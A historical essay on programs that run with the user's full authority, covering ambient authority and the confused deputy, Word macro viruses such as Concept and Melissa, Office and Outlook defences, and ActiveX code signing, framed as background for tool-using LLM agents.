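# What Office macros, ActiveX and browser extensions teach about giving scripts the user's authority

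## What it means for a script to act with the user's authority

An Office macro is a program stored in a document and run by the application that opens it. An ActiveX control is a Windows program component that a web page can have the browser download, install and run. A browser extension is an add-on that changes how the browser works and can often read and alter the pages a user visits. All three are small programs, here called "scripts", usually written by people the user has never met. In their early forms they ran with user authority, meaning they could do anything the logged-in user could, including reading and changing files, sending mail, using open accounts and running other programs. Attackers exploited each in turn, and software vendors responded with warnings, signatures, permissions, sandboxes and changed defaults. Since 2023 vendors have been giving similar authority to LLM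 agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a mailbox.

### Where the authority comes from

When someone logs on to Windows, the system checks the password and creates an access token, a record of the account's identity, groups and privileges. Every process that runs on the user's behalf gets a copy, according to Microsoft's documentation. When a program tries to open a protected file, Windows consults the token. A word processor and a card game that the same person starts normally carry the same identity, so Windows has no reason to let one open a file and refuse the other. (For LLM agents acting on a user's behalf, Microsoft now describes tokens that keep the user's identity but also record which kind of agent is acting.)

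This design is older than the personal computer. It comes from time-sharing machines, where many people used one computer and protection was mainly meant to keep them out of each other's data. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the standard account of the field, opens with an airline whose boarding agents may print the passenger list but whose reservation agents may not. In many of the systems it describes, the operating system labels each running program with a "principal", the identity accountable for what the program does, and checks that label against a list of who may use each file. The labels distinguish between people, but not between programs run by the same person.

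Home computers in the 1990s often didn't even separate one user from another. On Windows 98 and Windows Me, any software had full control of the machine, according to Microsoft's *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*. Windows NT 4.0 was better protected, but anyone who ran it as an administrator lost most of that added protection.

For a long time, it was reasonable to give a program all of its user's authority. A word processor has to open whichever letter the user picks, and nobody can list those letters in advance, so granting full authority saves a lot of trouble. The risk was tolerable as long as people chose their programs deliberately and opening a document only displayed text and figures.

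CIAC (1995), the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, relied on that second condition in April 1995 when it debunked "Good Times", a chain letter about a virus that supposedly struck anyone who read a certain email. CIAC thought this very unlikely because the characters in a message are "displayed, not executed". It acknowledged that attached files could carry viruses and that, on some MS-DOS machines, text on the screen could reprogram the keyboard. Its reasoning was generally sound for ordinary mail, but it failed for documents within months, when viruses written as Word macros began to spread.

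Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, written in 2000, says that if an attacker can persuade you to run his program, the computer is no longer yours. The program could change "will" to "won't" in every document, send rude emails to all your friends, or reformat the disk. The paper advises readers to refuse programs from strangers and, when a friend offers one, to find out whether she wrote it or got it from somewhere else.

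This law was a fair description of Windows in 2000, but it holds only where each program gets all of its user's authority. That is a design choice, although Microsoft presented the law as a consequence of how computers work, which no vendor could fix. Saltzer and Schroeder had already discussed the danger of a "borrowed program", one written by somebody else, which can use everything its borrower can. They thought that forbidding such programs, or auditing them all, would be far too expensive for most organisations. They proposed instead running the borrowed program in a domain of its own, where it could work without reaching the rest of the borrower's data.

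### Ambient authority and least privilege

Security researchers call inherited authority *ambient*. A program has it because of who started it, without anyone granting it for the task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines authority as ambient when a program does not have to select the authority it exercises. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone who is allowed through. In its example, a Unix program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under.

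The opposite rule, *least privilege*, is that a program should hold only the authority its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles, mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves fewer programs to check when a privilege may have been misused. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves careful review.

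Take a script that adds up one column of a single spreadsheet, budget.xlsx, and shows the total. It runs with user authority.

| | What the task needs | What the script holds | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Reading budget.xlsx | Reading every file the user can read | Contracts, private letters, saved passwords |
| Mail | Nothing | Sending mail as the user | A way to get stolen files out, and a trusted name for reaching new victims |
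| Folders | Nothing | Deleting any folder the user can delete | The power to destroy work or disrupt a business |

The gap is everything in the third column that is missing from the second. A ten-line script and a full accounting package have the same gap if the same user starts them, so an attacker may as well target whichever is easier to write or subvert.

The powers in different rows are also more dangerous together. A script that can read files can easily steal them if it can also send mail, but not if it has no way to send anything out. A script that can only send mail has little worth sending. *Confinement* is the problem of letting a program use data while making sure it cannot release them. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that anyone could solve it completely on a shared computer, where a program might signal to an outsider just by varying how often it fetches memory from disk.

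Even so, partial limits help a lot. If the script could only read budget.xlsx and display a number, an attacker in full control of it could show the user a wrong total. That might cost the user money, but the attacker couldn't reach the letters, the mailbox or the folders.

Ordinary file permissions are poorly suited to least privilege, which means giving each program only the authority it needs. They apply to user accounts, and every program a person runs shares that person's account. Miller and colleagues therefore judge least privilege infeasible under the standard Unix and Windows NT file permissions, however carefully an administrator sets them. The system would have to assign authority to each running program separately.

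### The confused deputy

Excess authority is dangerous even in a program written without bad intent. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory named SYSX. Customers running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. To collect statistics on which language features customers used, Tymshare's engineers had the compiler write to a file in SYSX called STAT, so they gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because of the licence, the operating system allowed the compiler to write to BILL, and the debugging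 output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody else later granted the licence.

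Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given request. A program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using it on their behalf is therefore called a confused deputy. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and other things besides files needed protecting. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

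Hardy's preferred solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no right to BILL would have no capability for it, so the trick would fail. Miller and colleagues agree, but caution that removing ambient authority makes confusion avoidable, not impossible. A program that holds several capabilities and tries each one until an operation succeeds is still easy to fool.

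The spreadsheet script can become a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose the script opens any workbook named in a cell and includes its figures in a summary. A supplier who cannot read the company's salary file types the file's name into a cell and sends the spreadsheet to the user for checking. The script opens the salary file with the user's authority and adds the salaries to the summary, which the supplier can read if the user sends it back.

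### Three ways a script goes wrong

A script may be *hostile* from the start, written to steal or destroy. Hardy calls this kind of program, the Trojan horse, the companion problem to the confused deputy, because it also exploits the authority a user gives a program by running it.

A script may be *honest but flawed*, and an attacker who had no part in writing it can then control it through the data it reads. Examples include the compiler at Tymshare and the helper programs that early web browsers used to display files from the network. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) warned that an adversary could have written those files, and the helpers were usually too complex to be free of bugs.

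A script may also be safe, and its publisher honest, when users install it. That can change if the developer sells the script, or if a thief gets into the developer's account and sends out an update. Users whose original decision was sound then run different code under the same name and with the same authority.

Microsoft's sandwich test helps mainly with hostile scripts. It is less useful for a flawed script written in good faith by someone the user trusts. Users who applied the test at installation are also unlikely to repeat it a year later, when the publisher has changed.

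### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask the user with a permission prompt, a dialog in which the user allows or refuses an action. This leaves the decision to the person who knows what the task is, though that person often cannot tell what the script will do. Saltzer and Schroeder also explain, in their principle of psychological acceptability, that people make mistakes when they have to translate what they want to protect into a very different language. A user who sees "Enable macros?" may not realize that agreeing could let a stranger read their letters.

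Vendors can also *identify the publisher*, mainly through code signing. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual procedure. The signer generates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps one private. A certification authority confirms the signer's identity and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that name. The signer signs the code with the private key, and the recipient's computer checks the signature with the public key. A successful check establishes who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has changed it since.

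A valid signature does not establish that the code is safe. The threats that Cooper and colleagues list include stolen private keys and signatures on malicious code. Signing does not remove flaws, so the signature on an exploitable script remains valid while an attacker controls the script. Signing detects tampering by an outsider who lacks the key, but not changes made by a new owner who acquired the key along with the business.

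To *limit the program* is to accept that it may misbehave and reduce what it can reach. The usual tool is a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. Goldberg and colleagues proposed one for browser helpers. Peterson, Bishop and Pandey (2002), in *A Flexible Containment Mechanism for Executing Untrusted Code*, noted that sandboxes were already widely used and came in many forms, each with limitations that narrowed where it could be used. Of the four remedies, only this one works the same way against hostile, flawed and altered scripts, because it does not depend on anyone judging the script correctly. But a script needs access to documents to be useful for editing them, and hostile, flawed and altered scripts can use any access that a vendor allows for honest ones.

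Finally, vendors can *change the default*, which is what happens when nobody makes a choice. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for starting from no access and granting it case by case. They reasoned that when a system wrongly refuses access, somebody complains and an engineer fixes it, but wrongly allowed access doesn't disrupt normal use, so the error may stay hidden for years. A strict default can suddenly stop the work of people with legitimate scripts, and vendors have often been slow to impose that on paying customers.

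### A short timeline

- 1995: Word macro viruses begin to spread through ordinary documents.
- 1996: Microsoft brings ActiveX controls to web pages with Internet Explorer 3.
- 1999: The Melissa macro virus mails itself to contacts from its victims' address books.
- 2004: Mozilla releases Firefox 1.0, whose extensions run with the browser's full authority.
- 2010: Google brings extensions to the stable version of Chrome. Each has a manifest, a file that declares the permissions it wants.
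- 2015: Microsoft leaves ActiveX out of its new browser, Edge.
- 2022: Microsoft starts blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet.

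## Word macros and mail worms, 1995–2000

### Why a Word document could carry a program

Microsoft put a programming language into Word to save people repetitive work. *Microsoft Office 2000 Executable Content Security Risks and Countermeasures*, a US National Security Agency (NSA) report by Christman, Kolencik and colleagues (2002), gives the example of printing only the current page. This took four mouse clicks, which a user could record as a macro and run from one button. Arthur, in *Following the wrong script*, traces the idea to Bill Gates, who wanted Office to handle chores such as formatting text and checking submitted forms. Microsoft (1999) put the number of professional solutions built on Office at more than 2.3 million, so removing macros would have broken much of its customers' work.

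Word 6, the common version in 1995, used a macro language called WordBasic. It was ordinary BASIC with hundreds of added commands for handling documents, according to Muttik's *Macro Viruses* (1999), a series of articles in *Virus Bulletin*.

Word automatically ran any macro that had one of five reserved names, including AutoOpen and AutoClose, when the matching event occurred. AutoOpen was meant to set up the working environment a document needed. Gordon noted in *What a (Winword.)Concept* that Word ran it by default without asking or alerting the user. CIAC's *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996) explained that a macro could also run by replacing a Word command with the same name, such as FileSave, and that users had no way to switch this off. They could suppress AutoOpen by holding down Shift while opening a file, if they knew to do so. Word's online help also described a start-up option for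 disabling automatic macros, but CIAC found that it didn't work.

Word 6 allowed macros only in templates, which are files that store styles and settings for other documents to use. This restriction gave little protection because Word ignored a file's name when deciding what kind of file it was. Anyone could rename a template from .dot to .doc, and it would open like an ordinary document. Word loaded one template, Normal.dot, every time it started, so a macro stored there was available in every document the user opened.

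Gordon wrote that Word had "no concept of privilege", so a macro that arrived in a stranger's document could permanently change how Word worked. In an earlier NSA report, *Microsoft Office 97 Executable Content Security Risks and Countermeasures*, Breon and Katano (1999) found that a Word macro could also act well beyond Word, limited essentially only by the user's own privileges.

### Early warnings and the Lotus exception

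Researchers saw the danger of macro viruses years ahead. Fred Cohen and Ralf Burger discussed them in the 1980s, and Harold Highland wrote a security paper about them in 1989, according to O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*, a chapter from a book on malicious code. Antivirus companies were puzzled that no macro viruses had appeared for the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 or the word processor WordPerfect.

The Lotus macro language was too weak to hide a virus. Muttik explains that researchers had shown long before that a Lotus macro could copy itself from file to file, but it could reach files only through the program's menus, so the user would have seen the infection on the screen. CIAC put more weight on automatic execution, which it considered the feature that makes a macro virus possible. Word macros could both start on their own and copy themselves without showing anything.

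In December 1994 Joel McNamara, a researcher, demonstrated a Word macro virus in *Document Macro Viruses*, a paper that took the "Good Times" hoax as its starting point. The paper was itself a Word document containing a harmless virus. When a reader closed it, an AutoClose macro copied itself into Normal.dot and showed a message at each step. McNamara warned that a hostile version could delete files or email private ones to others, and he expected virus writers to discover the method soon.

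McNamara also proposed a remedy in which the application would ask the user for permission before running an automatic macro. The prompt would be on by default, but users who found it tiresome could turn it off. Microsoft later adopted much the same design, including the option to disable the prompt.

### Concept

Concept, the first macro virus to spread among the public, appeared in the summer of 1995. It needed only a few short macros:

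1. The user opens an infected document, and Word runs its AutoOpen macro.
2. The macro checks whether Word already has a macro called PayLoad, a sign of earlier infection, or one called FileSaveAs, which would get in the way. If it finds either, it stops.
3. Otherwise it copies four macros into Normal.dot. One of them is named FileSaveAs, so it replaces Word's Save As command.
4. It shows a box containing the number 1. This was apparently meant to count infections, but the author used two different names for the counter, so it never advanced.
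5. When the user next chooses Save As, or saves a new document for the first time, the replacement command shows the usual dialog and also copies the virus into the file, complete with a fresh AutoOpen.
6. The user passes the document to a colleague, whose copy of Word becomes infected when the colleague opens it.

Wells explains in *Concept* that an infected document infected only the Normal.dot template, which in turn infected only documents. Deleting the macros from Normal.dot cleaned Word until the user opened another infected file. The PayLoad macro never ran and contained only the comment "That's enough to prove my point". Gordon pointed out that a trivial change would have made it active and destructive.

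Microsoft helped spread the virus. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported in September 1995 that the company had unwittingly included Concept on a CD-ROM for hardware manufacturers testing Windows 95. The Independent reported that a disc of programming documents Microsoft sent to software companies also carried it. Wells, who names the Digital Equipment Corporation as another distributor, thought these discs were the main reason Concept spread so fast. Breon and Katano repeat an allegation that somebody at Microsoft wrote the virus as a demonstration. Arthur says the company never confirmed this.

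By July 1996, Wells judged Concept the most common virus in the world. Antivirus products were poorly prepared for it because they had concentrated on programs and disk boot sectors, and Word's file format was much harder to analyse. *Virus Bulletin* tested 24 scanners that month, and eight missed Concept on their default settings.

Other viruses did damage. CIAC's February 1996 bulletin described one called Hot, which waited about 14 days and then emptied each document as the user opened it. Muttik counted about 5,000 macro viruses by September 1999. Many of them arose by accident, because Word 6 sometimes garbled macros while copying them and the damaged copies often still worked. One virus, Npad, had about 200 variants as a result. The variants made it harder for scanners to rely on lists of known viruses.

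### The macro warning

Word already had an optional prompt, shown before it saved changes to Normal.dot, that could have stopped Concept. Wells found it unhelpful because the message only gave users the choice of whether to save changes that affected the global template, with "Yes" as the default answer. It did not mention viruses, so a user who did not already know why the question mattered would probably choose "Yes".

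Microsoft's first dedicated tool recognized only Concept. A second version alerted users to any document containing macros, and Microsoft then built a similar warning into Word 7.0a and Word 97. Word 97 users saw a message that the document contained macros or customizations and that some macros might carry harmful viruses. They could disable the macros (the default), enable them, or not open the document.

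The warning was an improvement on silent execution because a user who wanted only to read a letter could disable the macros and read it safely. But Word could detect only that a document had macros, not what they would do, so it showed the same warning for a virus, a company's expense form and a macro the user had written that morning. Christman and colleagues criticized Office 97 for frequent false alarms, which taught people to ignore the dialog. They also noted that Office 97 had no way to accept macros from some sources and refuse others.

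The dialog also had a checkbox for turning off all future warnings. Users had to turn them back on through the menus, by a route that Christman and colleagues considered far from obvious, and a company's administrator could not force employees to keep the warnings on. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Word Macro Viruses*, Microsoft advised a user tired of the prompts against disabling them, but also gave four steps for doing so.

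Word also skipped the warning for files in the templates folder, on the assumption that users knew what they had saved there. Concept and many later viruses copied themselves into Normal.dot, a file in that folder, so a virus that got past the warning once could run from there without triggering it again.

The design relied on users reading the dialog each time and being able to judge a macro from the document it came in. An outbreak tested this assumption before researchers measured how people respond to such prompts.

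### Melissa

At about 2 p.m. US Eastern time on Friday 26 March 1999, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a computer security response team at Carnegie Mellon University, began receiving reports of a new Word virus. Victims received an email with the subject "Important Message From" followed by the name of someone they probably knew. The text said the attachment was the document they had asked for. The attachment, at first list.doc, contained a macro and references to pornographic websites.

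CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-99-04-Melissa-Macro-Virus* (1999) describes what happened when someone opened an infected document with macros enabled. The virus first lowered Word's macro security setting so that later macros would run without a warning. It then checked the Windows registry, where programs store their settings, for a mark showing that it had already sent its messages. If there was no mark, it used Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, to send the infected document to the first 50 entries in every address book the user could read, and then left the mark. It also infected Word's Normal.dot template so that new documents would carry the virus.

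Melissa needed no newly discovered flaw in Word or Outlook, because the user's authority already let it change settings, read an address book and send mail. Breon and Katano noted that nothing would prevent such a macro from also signing its messages with the victim's digital signature, so even a signed message from a friend might be one the friend had not chosen to send.

The virus could also leak private files. If it infected a user's report and a colleague opened that report, the colleague's computer could mail the report to 50 strangers.

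By Monday 29 March, Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers, according to CERT/CC (1999), which received first-hand reports from over 300 organisations. One site received 32,000 infected messages in 45 minutes, and some sites had to take their mail systems offline. *Computer Virus Experts on Lookout for Melissa* (Los Angeles Times) reported that Microsoft was among the victims and limited its email while it dealt with the problem.

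The speed follows from simple arithmetic. If each infected computer sends 50 messages and one recipient in ten opens the document and lets the macro run, each infection produces five more. One infected computer leads to 5, then 25, then 125, and the seventh generation has 78,125. If each generation takes about ten hours, seven of them fit between Friday afternoon and Monday afternoon.

| Recipients who run the macro | New infections from each victim | Size of the seventh generation |
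|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 78,125 |
| 5% | 2.5 | About 610 |
| 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.5 | Effectively none |

In real outbreaks, address books overlap, which slows the spread, but a single entry may be a mailing list with hundreds of members. In the table, a warning that stops half the people who would otherwise run the macro shrinks the seventh generation by a factor of 128, yet the outbreak keeps growing and passes 78,000 new infections six generations later. The growth stops only if fewer than one recipient in 50 runs the macro.

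Melissa's victims usually had to open the attachment and permit macros. However, CERT/CC noted that unpatched copies of Word 97 might trust macros in templates, which could let the virus run without a warning. Breon and Katano therefore went slightly too far in thinking that Word's built-in warning could easily have prevented Melissa because every victim had either enabled the macros or turned the warning off earlier.

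Word's macro warning generally worked as Microsoft had designed it, but Melissa spread anyway. The message came from an acquaintance and was worded as a reply to the recipient's request, and Word showed the same dialog it showed for any harmless form. A suspicious user who disabled the macros and opened Word's list of them would not have found Melissa there, because its code was attached to the document-opening event and was visible only in the programming editor.

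### Security levels and signed macros in Office 2000

Microsoft had already designed new protections for Office 2000, which was close to release, when Melissa struck. A white paper by Microsoft (1999), published in March and updated on 2 April, describes three security levels and a way for authors to sign their macros. The table below, based on Microsoft's *Using Signed Office VBA Projects*, covers unsigned macros and those with valid signatures.

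| Level | Unsigned macros | Signed by a trusted source | Signed by a source not yet trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Disabled without notice | Run without a prompt | Run only if the user agrees to trust the source in future |
| Medium | User chooses | Run without a prompt | User chooses |
| Low | Run without a prompt | Run without a prompt | Run without a prompt |

Word 2000 set macro security to High by default. A user who opened Melissa on that setting would have seen the document but no prompt about macros, and so could not have chosen the wrong option. Excel and PowerPoint still showed a prompt by default.

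Microsoft expected legitimate authors to sign their macros, so that users could treat unsigned ones as suspicious. Old, unsigned macros no longer ran in Word, and the white paper's advice was to add signatures. Macros in the older Excel 4 style could not be signed, and Excel could not fully disable them, so at the High security setting it would not open workbooks that contained them. Some companies still relied on these macros, and Microsoft provided a registry setting to make an exception.

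Under the High setting, users also could not allow a signed macro from a new source just once. To enable it, they had to tick "Always trust macros from this source", and from then on every macro with that signature ran silently. Christman and colleagues warned that an honest author might sign a document that was already infected. Microsoft knew of this danger and suggested that authors use an unverified certificate named "Do Not Trust Me, Goofy" for daily work and save the real one for files they had checked.

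According to the white paper, Office had very little defence against malicious code once a user had mistakenly let it run. The code might lower the security level or add its own author to the trusted list. On Windows NT and Windows 2000, but not on Windows 95 or 98, an administrator could prevent this by storing the settings in a part of the registry that ordinary users, and therefore their macros, could not change.

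Administrators who locked the settings no longer had to rely on each employee's judgement. Home users still had to decide which publishers to trust, and could choose the Low setting if the prompts annoyed them. Microsoft thought Low was reasonable for people with an up-to-date virus scanner, though it admitted that scanners would miss new viruses.

### ILOVEYOU and the Outlook update

The next major outbreak, ILOVEYOU (also called Love Letter), began spreading in early May 2000 as an email attachment. The attachment was a program written in VBScript, a scripting language that Windows itself could run. Opening it ran the program without involving Word, so Word's macro settings had no effect. Christman and colleagues attribute the success of both Melissa and ILOVEYOU to users ignoring or disabling the macro warning, but that explanation fits only Melissa.

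The attachment was named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. The last three letters identified it as a script, but the University of Queensland (2000) warned that computers might not display them, which would make the file look like plain text.

The script used Outlook to mail itself to every entry in every address book, whereas Melissa had stopped at 50. It also overwrote certain types of file on local and network drives with copies of itself, so the originals were difficult or impossible to recover. Anyone who later opened one of those files ran the script again. By the afternoon of 8 May, CERT/CC (2000) had reports of more than 500,000 affected computers at over 650 sites.

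CERT/CC observed that recipients would probably recognize the sender, and advised people not to run emailed code from anyone unless they knew first-hand where it came from. That standard demanded more than being wary of strangers. Both Melissa and ILOVEYOU arrived from friends and colleagues who did not know they had sent anything.

The previous summer, Microsoft had tried a mild precaution, an update for Outlook 97 and 98 that made users save certain types of attachment to disk before opening them. *Outlook E-mail Attachment Security Update* described this as "an extra chance to consider the safety of the attached file", and cautioned that the file was just as dangerous once saved. The precaution depended on users making better decisions when they paused. The update exempted Word documents, so it would not have slowed Melissa.

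On 15 May 2000, Microsoft (2000) announced a much stricter update, calling it an "unprecedented step" that would limit popular features of Outlook. Microsoft released it on 7 June, after a three-week delay according to Computerworld's *Outlook patch ships* (2000).

The update blocked 38 types of attachment, including programs and VBScript files. Microsoft's *Information About the Outlook E-mail Security Update* explains that users could not open, save or print a blocked file from Outlook. For these files, Microsoft no longer relied on the recipient's judgement. Someone who needed a blocked file had to get it another way, and only administrators of certain company mail servers could change the list of blocked types.

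But a list of dangerous file types is safe only if it is complete. If a user installed a program that ran files ending in .xyz, Outlook treated those files as ordinary attachments until an administrator added the type to the list. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended the opposite, a strict default. Word documents were not on the list either, so Outlook still delivered the macros in them, and Word's settings determined whether those macros ran.

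The other main part of the update, the Object Model Guard, limited what a script could do once it was running. When another program tried to read the address book or send mail through Outlook, Outlook showed a dialog asking the user to confirm. A macro like Melissa could still run, but it could no longer mail itself through Outlook without anyone noticing. According to Microsoft's *Developer Information About the Outlook E-mail Security Update*, the guard applied even to digitally signed programs, so a program could not use the mailbox freely just because its author was known.

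The Outlook guard came much closer to least privilege than the macro warning had, because users had to approve a specific action, such as sending mail, just before it happened. It still relied on users to tell a legitimate request from a hostile one, which was not always easy, since software that synchronized a handheld organiser with Outlook could trigger the same dialogs. The guard also covered only Outlook, so a script that reached the computer by another route still had the user's authority over everything else and could overwrite the user's files.

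Customers who kept Outlook 97, 98 or 2000 also had to find, download and install the right version of the update themselves to get attachment blocking. Microsoft made it standard in Outlook 2002 and 2003, according to its *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook*.

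## ActiveX and the choice of signatures over a sandbox, 1996–2008

A Word macro travelled inside a document that the user wanted for other reasons. In 1996, Microsoft's Internet Explorer 3.0 let web pages deliver programs openly. A page could call for an ActiveX control, such as a stock ticker or a RealAudio player, and the browser would fetch and run it. Microsoft put no technical limit on what the control could do with the user's computer. It relied on a digital signature to show the user who had published the control.

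### From a web page to native code

CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000), the report of a meeting of twenty invited experts, and a Microsoft white paper, *Microsoft Authenticode Technology*, describe how a control got from a web page onto the computer:

1. The page contains an OBJECT tag, a piece of HTML with the control's class identifier (a long number unique to that control) and usually an address for downloading it.
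2. Internet Explorer looks up the identifier in the Windows registry. If the control is already installed, the browser goes straight to step 6.
3. Otherwise it downloads the control from the address in the tag. If that fails, it tries a list of other sites, which by default were Microsoft's own.
4. Windows checks the signature. It validates the publisher's certificate, uses the publisher's public key to recover a fingerprint of the code made at signing, and compares this with a fresh fingerprint of the downloaded file. If the two differ, somebody has changed the code or the keys do not match.
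5. The browser shows the publisher's name and asks whether to install the control. The user can also choose to trust that publisher from then on.
6. The browser loads the control into its own process and runs it as native machine code, with the user's full authority.

According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, a chapter from a book on web security, Internet Explorer assumed that a control already on the hard disk was safe and gave it unrestricted access without checking it again. When one person installed a control, everyone else who used the machine had it too, according to the workshop report.

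The user therefore faced an all-or-nothing choice in step 5. A user who wanted the stock ticker could not let it draw on the page while forbidding it to read files or send data elsewhere.

Internet Explorer 3.0 had three safety levels. At "high" it refused unsigned controls, at "medium" it asked the user about them, and at "low" it ran everything. Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) gives high as the default. The beta version had been laxer. When Gonzalez (1996) tried the beta on an ordinary Windows 95 computer that August, he saw a warning that an unsigned component might contain viruses.

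### Microsoft's case for accountability

Microsoft launched Authenticode, its code-signing system, on 7 August 1996, with VeriSign as the certification authority (Microsoft, 1996). A certificate cost $20 for an individual and $400 for a company. Applicants also had to take a "Software Publisher's Pledge" not to sign programs containing viruses (O'Reilly, *Microsoft’s Authenticode Technology*).

Microsoft pointed out that people already downloaded programs from websites they knew nothing about. If one of those programs reformatted the hard disk, they had no way to find out who wrote it or whether somebody had altered it on the way. The rival Netscape Navigator 3.0 ran plug-ins with the same power as ActiveX controls and checked no signatures. Microsoft predicted that once publishers were accountable for their code, software on the internet would become as trustworthy as software in shops.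 It also stated plainly that Authenticode did not verify that code was free of bugs or malicious intent, although the launch announcement had promised protection against the spread of malicious code.

Sun Microsystems had taken a different approach with Java applets, which are also small programs that a web page can deliver. An applet runs on a virtual machine, a layer of software between the program and the computer that can block the applet's actions. Browsers used this to keep applets in a sandbox, without access to the user's files. Microsoft supported the Java sandbox in its own browser and agreed that it was the right approach in many cases. But it argued that some useful programs have to do things a sandbox forbids, and for those it wanted accountability instead.

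Sun and Netscape partly agreed, since both were adding signatures so that users could let trusted applets out of the sandbox. But Java could also grant an applet one permission and withhold another. In RISKS Digest (1997), an online forum on computer risks, Sun's Java security architect Li Gong challenged Microsoft to explain how to set up Windows 95 so that a control could read and write files in one temporary folder and nowhere else. Three years later, the CERT workshop found that there was no mechanism for restricting a control's privileges from outside.

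Microsoft had meanwhile built finer permissions for Java. In June 1997 it announced that Internet Explorer 4.0 would let users and administrators decide which capabilities an applet could have (Microsoft, 1997). For ActiveX it offered security zones, which applied different settings to different groups of websites, and a way for administrators to choose which publishers' controls could run. A company could use these to accept controls from its parts supplier but not from the rest of the web. Neither feature limited what a control could do once it was running.

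| | Unsigned Java applet | Signed Java applet in Internet Explorer 4.0 | ActiveX control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Code for a virtual machine | Code for a virtual machine | Native machine code |
| What it can reach | What the sandbox allows | The permissions listed in its signature, if local policy allows them | Whatever the user can reach |
| If it tries to do more | The virtual machine refuses | The virtual machine stops it | Nothing intervenes |

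### Was a control worse than any other program?

Microsoft's engineers often defended ActiveX by comparing it with software from a shop. On Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, Leach (1997), who worked for Microsoft, wrote that having no sandbox was different from having no security. Leach considered a signed control safer than a program from a shop, because the signature guaranteed that nobody had tampered with it. Cox (1997) asked when Leach had last visited a shop where every package he looked at installed itself and ran. Leach replied that CD-ROMs did almost exactly that, and that controls ran without asking only if the user had already agreed to trust the publisher. But Donnerhacke (1997) had reported earlier that day that the browser's medium setting accepted any certified control without asking the user.

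Leach was right that a signature protects against tampering and a cardboard box does not, but the comparison was weaker on accountability. Jerry Leichter pointed out in RISKS Digest that selling boxed software takes money, printing and dealings with distributors, and leaves records at each stage. Online distribution removed nearly all of these requirements and records, which made attacks cheaper and more anonymous, and a $20 certificate restored only a small part of what was lost.

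Leichter also noticed that a hostile control's signature, the evidence against it, was stored on the computer under attack. Windows 95 had no internal protection, so the control could delete the signature immediately. It could also wait until its hundredth run before doing harm, or alter another program to do the harm later. Li Gong doubted that publishers would pay even if a victim traced them, because the software industry had never accepted serious legal liability for its products.

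In *The Lame Blame of ActiveX*, the journalist Seltzer (2005) defended ActiveX more narrowly. He argued that any browser lets people download and run an ordinary program, that ActiveX at least showed them a signature first, and that a signed Java applet could also do dangerous things once a user had agreed. His argument is sound for a deliberately hostile program that persuades someone to accept it. Such a program was about as dangerous through ActiveX as through any other download, though ActiveX made accepting it much easier.

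### Exploder

On 17 June 1996 Fred McLain, a programmer from the Seattle area, tested Microsoft's new system by posting a control called Exploder on a public website. It waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and, on computers with the right power management, switched off the machine. It did no lasting damage, but McLain said it could as easily have reformatted the disk, and he advised people to use Netscape's browser instead.

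By default, Internet Explorer 3.0 would have refused the original, unsigned Exploder. McLain therefore got an individual certificate from VeriSign and had signed the control by 23 August. A user who visited the page would now see a valid certificate with McLain's name on it.

Microsoft replied that this was accountability at work, because the user had irrefutable proof of who had published Exploder and could complain to McLain or, in extreme cases, take action. Microsoft and VeriSign also accused McLain of breaking the publisher's pledge, and called the control an attack rather than a demonstration. After several weeks of argument, VeriSign revoked the certificate. According to O'Reilly, this was the first time VeriSign had revoked a certificate without the holder's permission.

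The revocation did little for people using Internet Explorer 3.0, which could not check with VeriSign whether a certificate was still valid. They could still visit McLain's page and have their computers switched off. According to O'Reilly's chapter, version 3.0.1, released soon afterwards, could check. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's June 1997 announcement, in which the company offered users of version 3.0 a check that code had been signed while the certificate was in force, but put off revocation checking until version 4.0.

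Supporters of ActiveX considered the episode a success because VeriSign had identified the author and withdrawn the certificate. But McLain had never hidden his identity, and the damage was obvious within seconds. A thief would have used a false name or a stolen key and done less visible harm. O'Reilly describes a hypothetical control that shows an animation while planting a virus that activates three months later. The victims would have to trace the virus to the control, find the group that signed it, choose a court and pay for lawyers, and by then the group might have no money or no longer exist.

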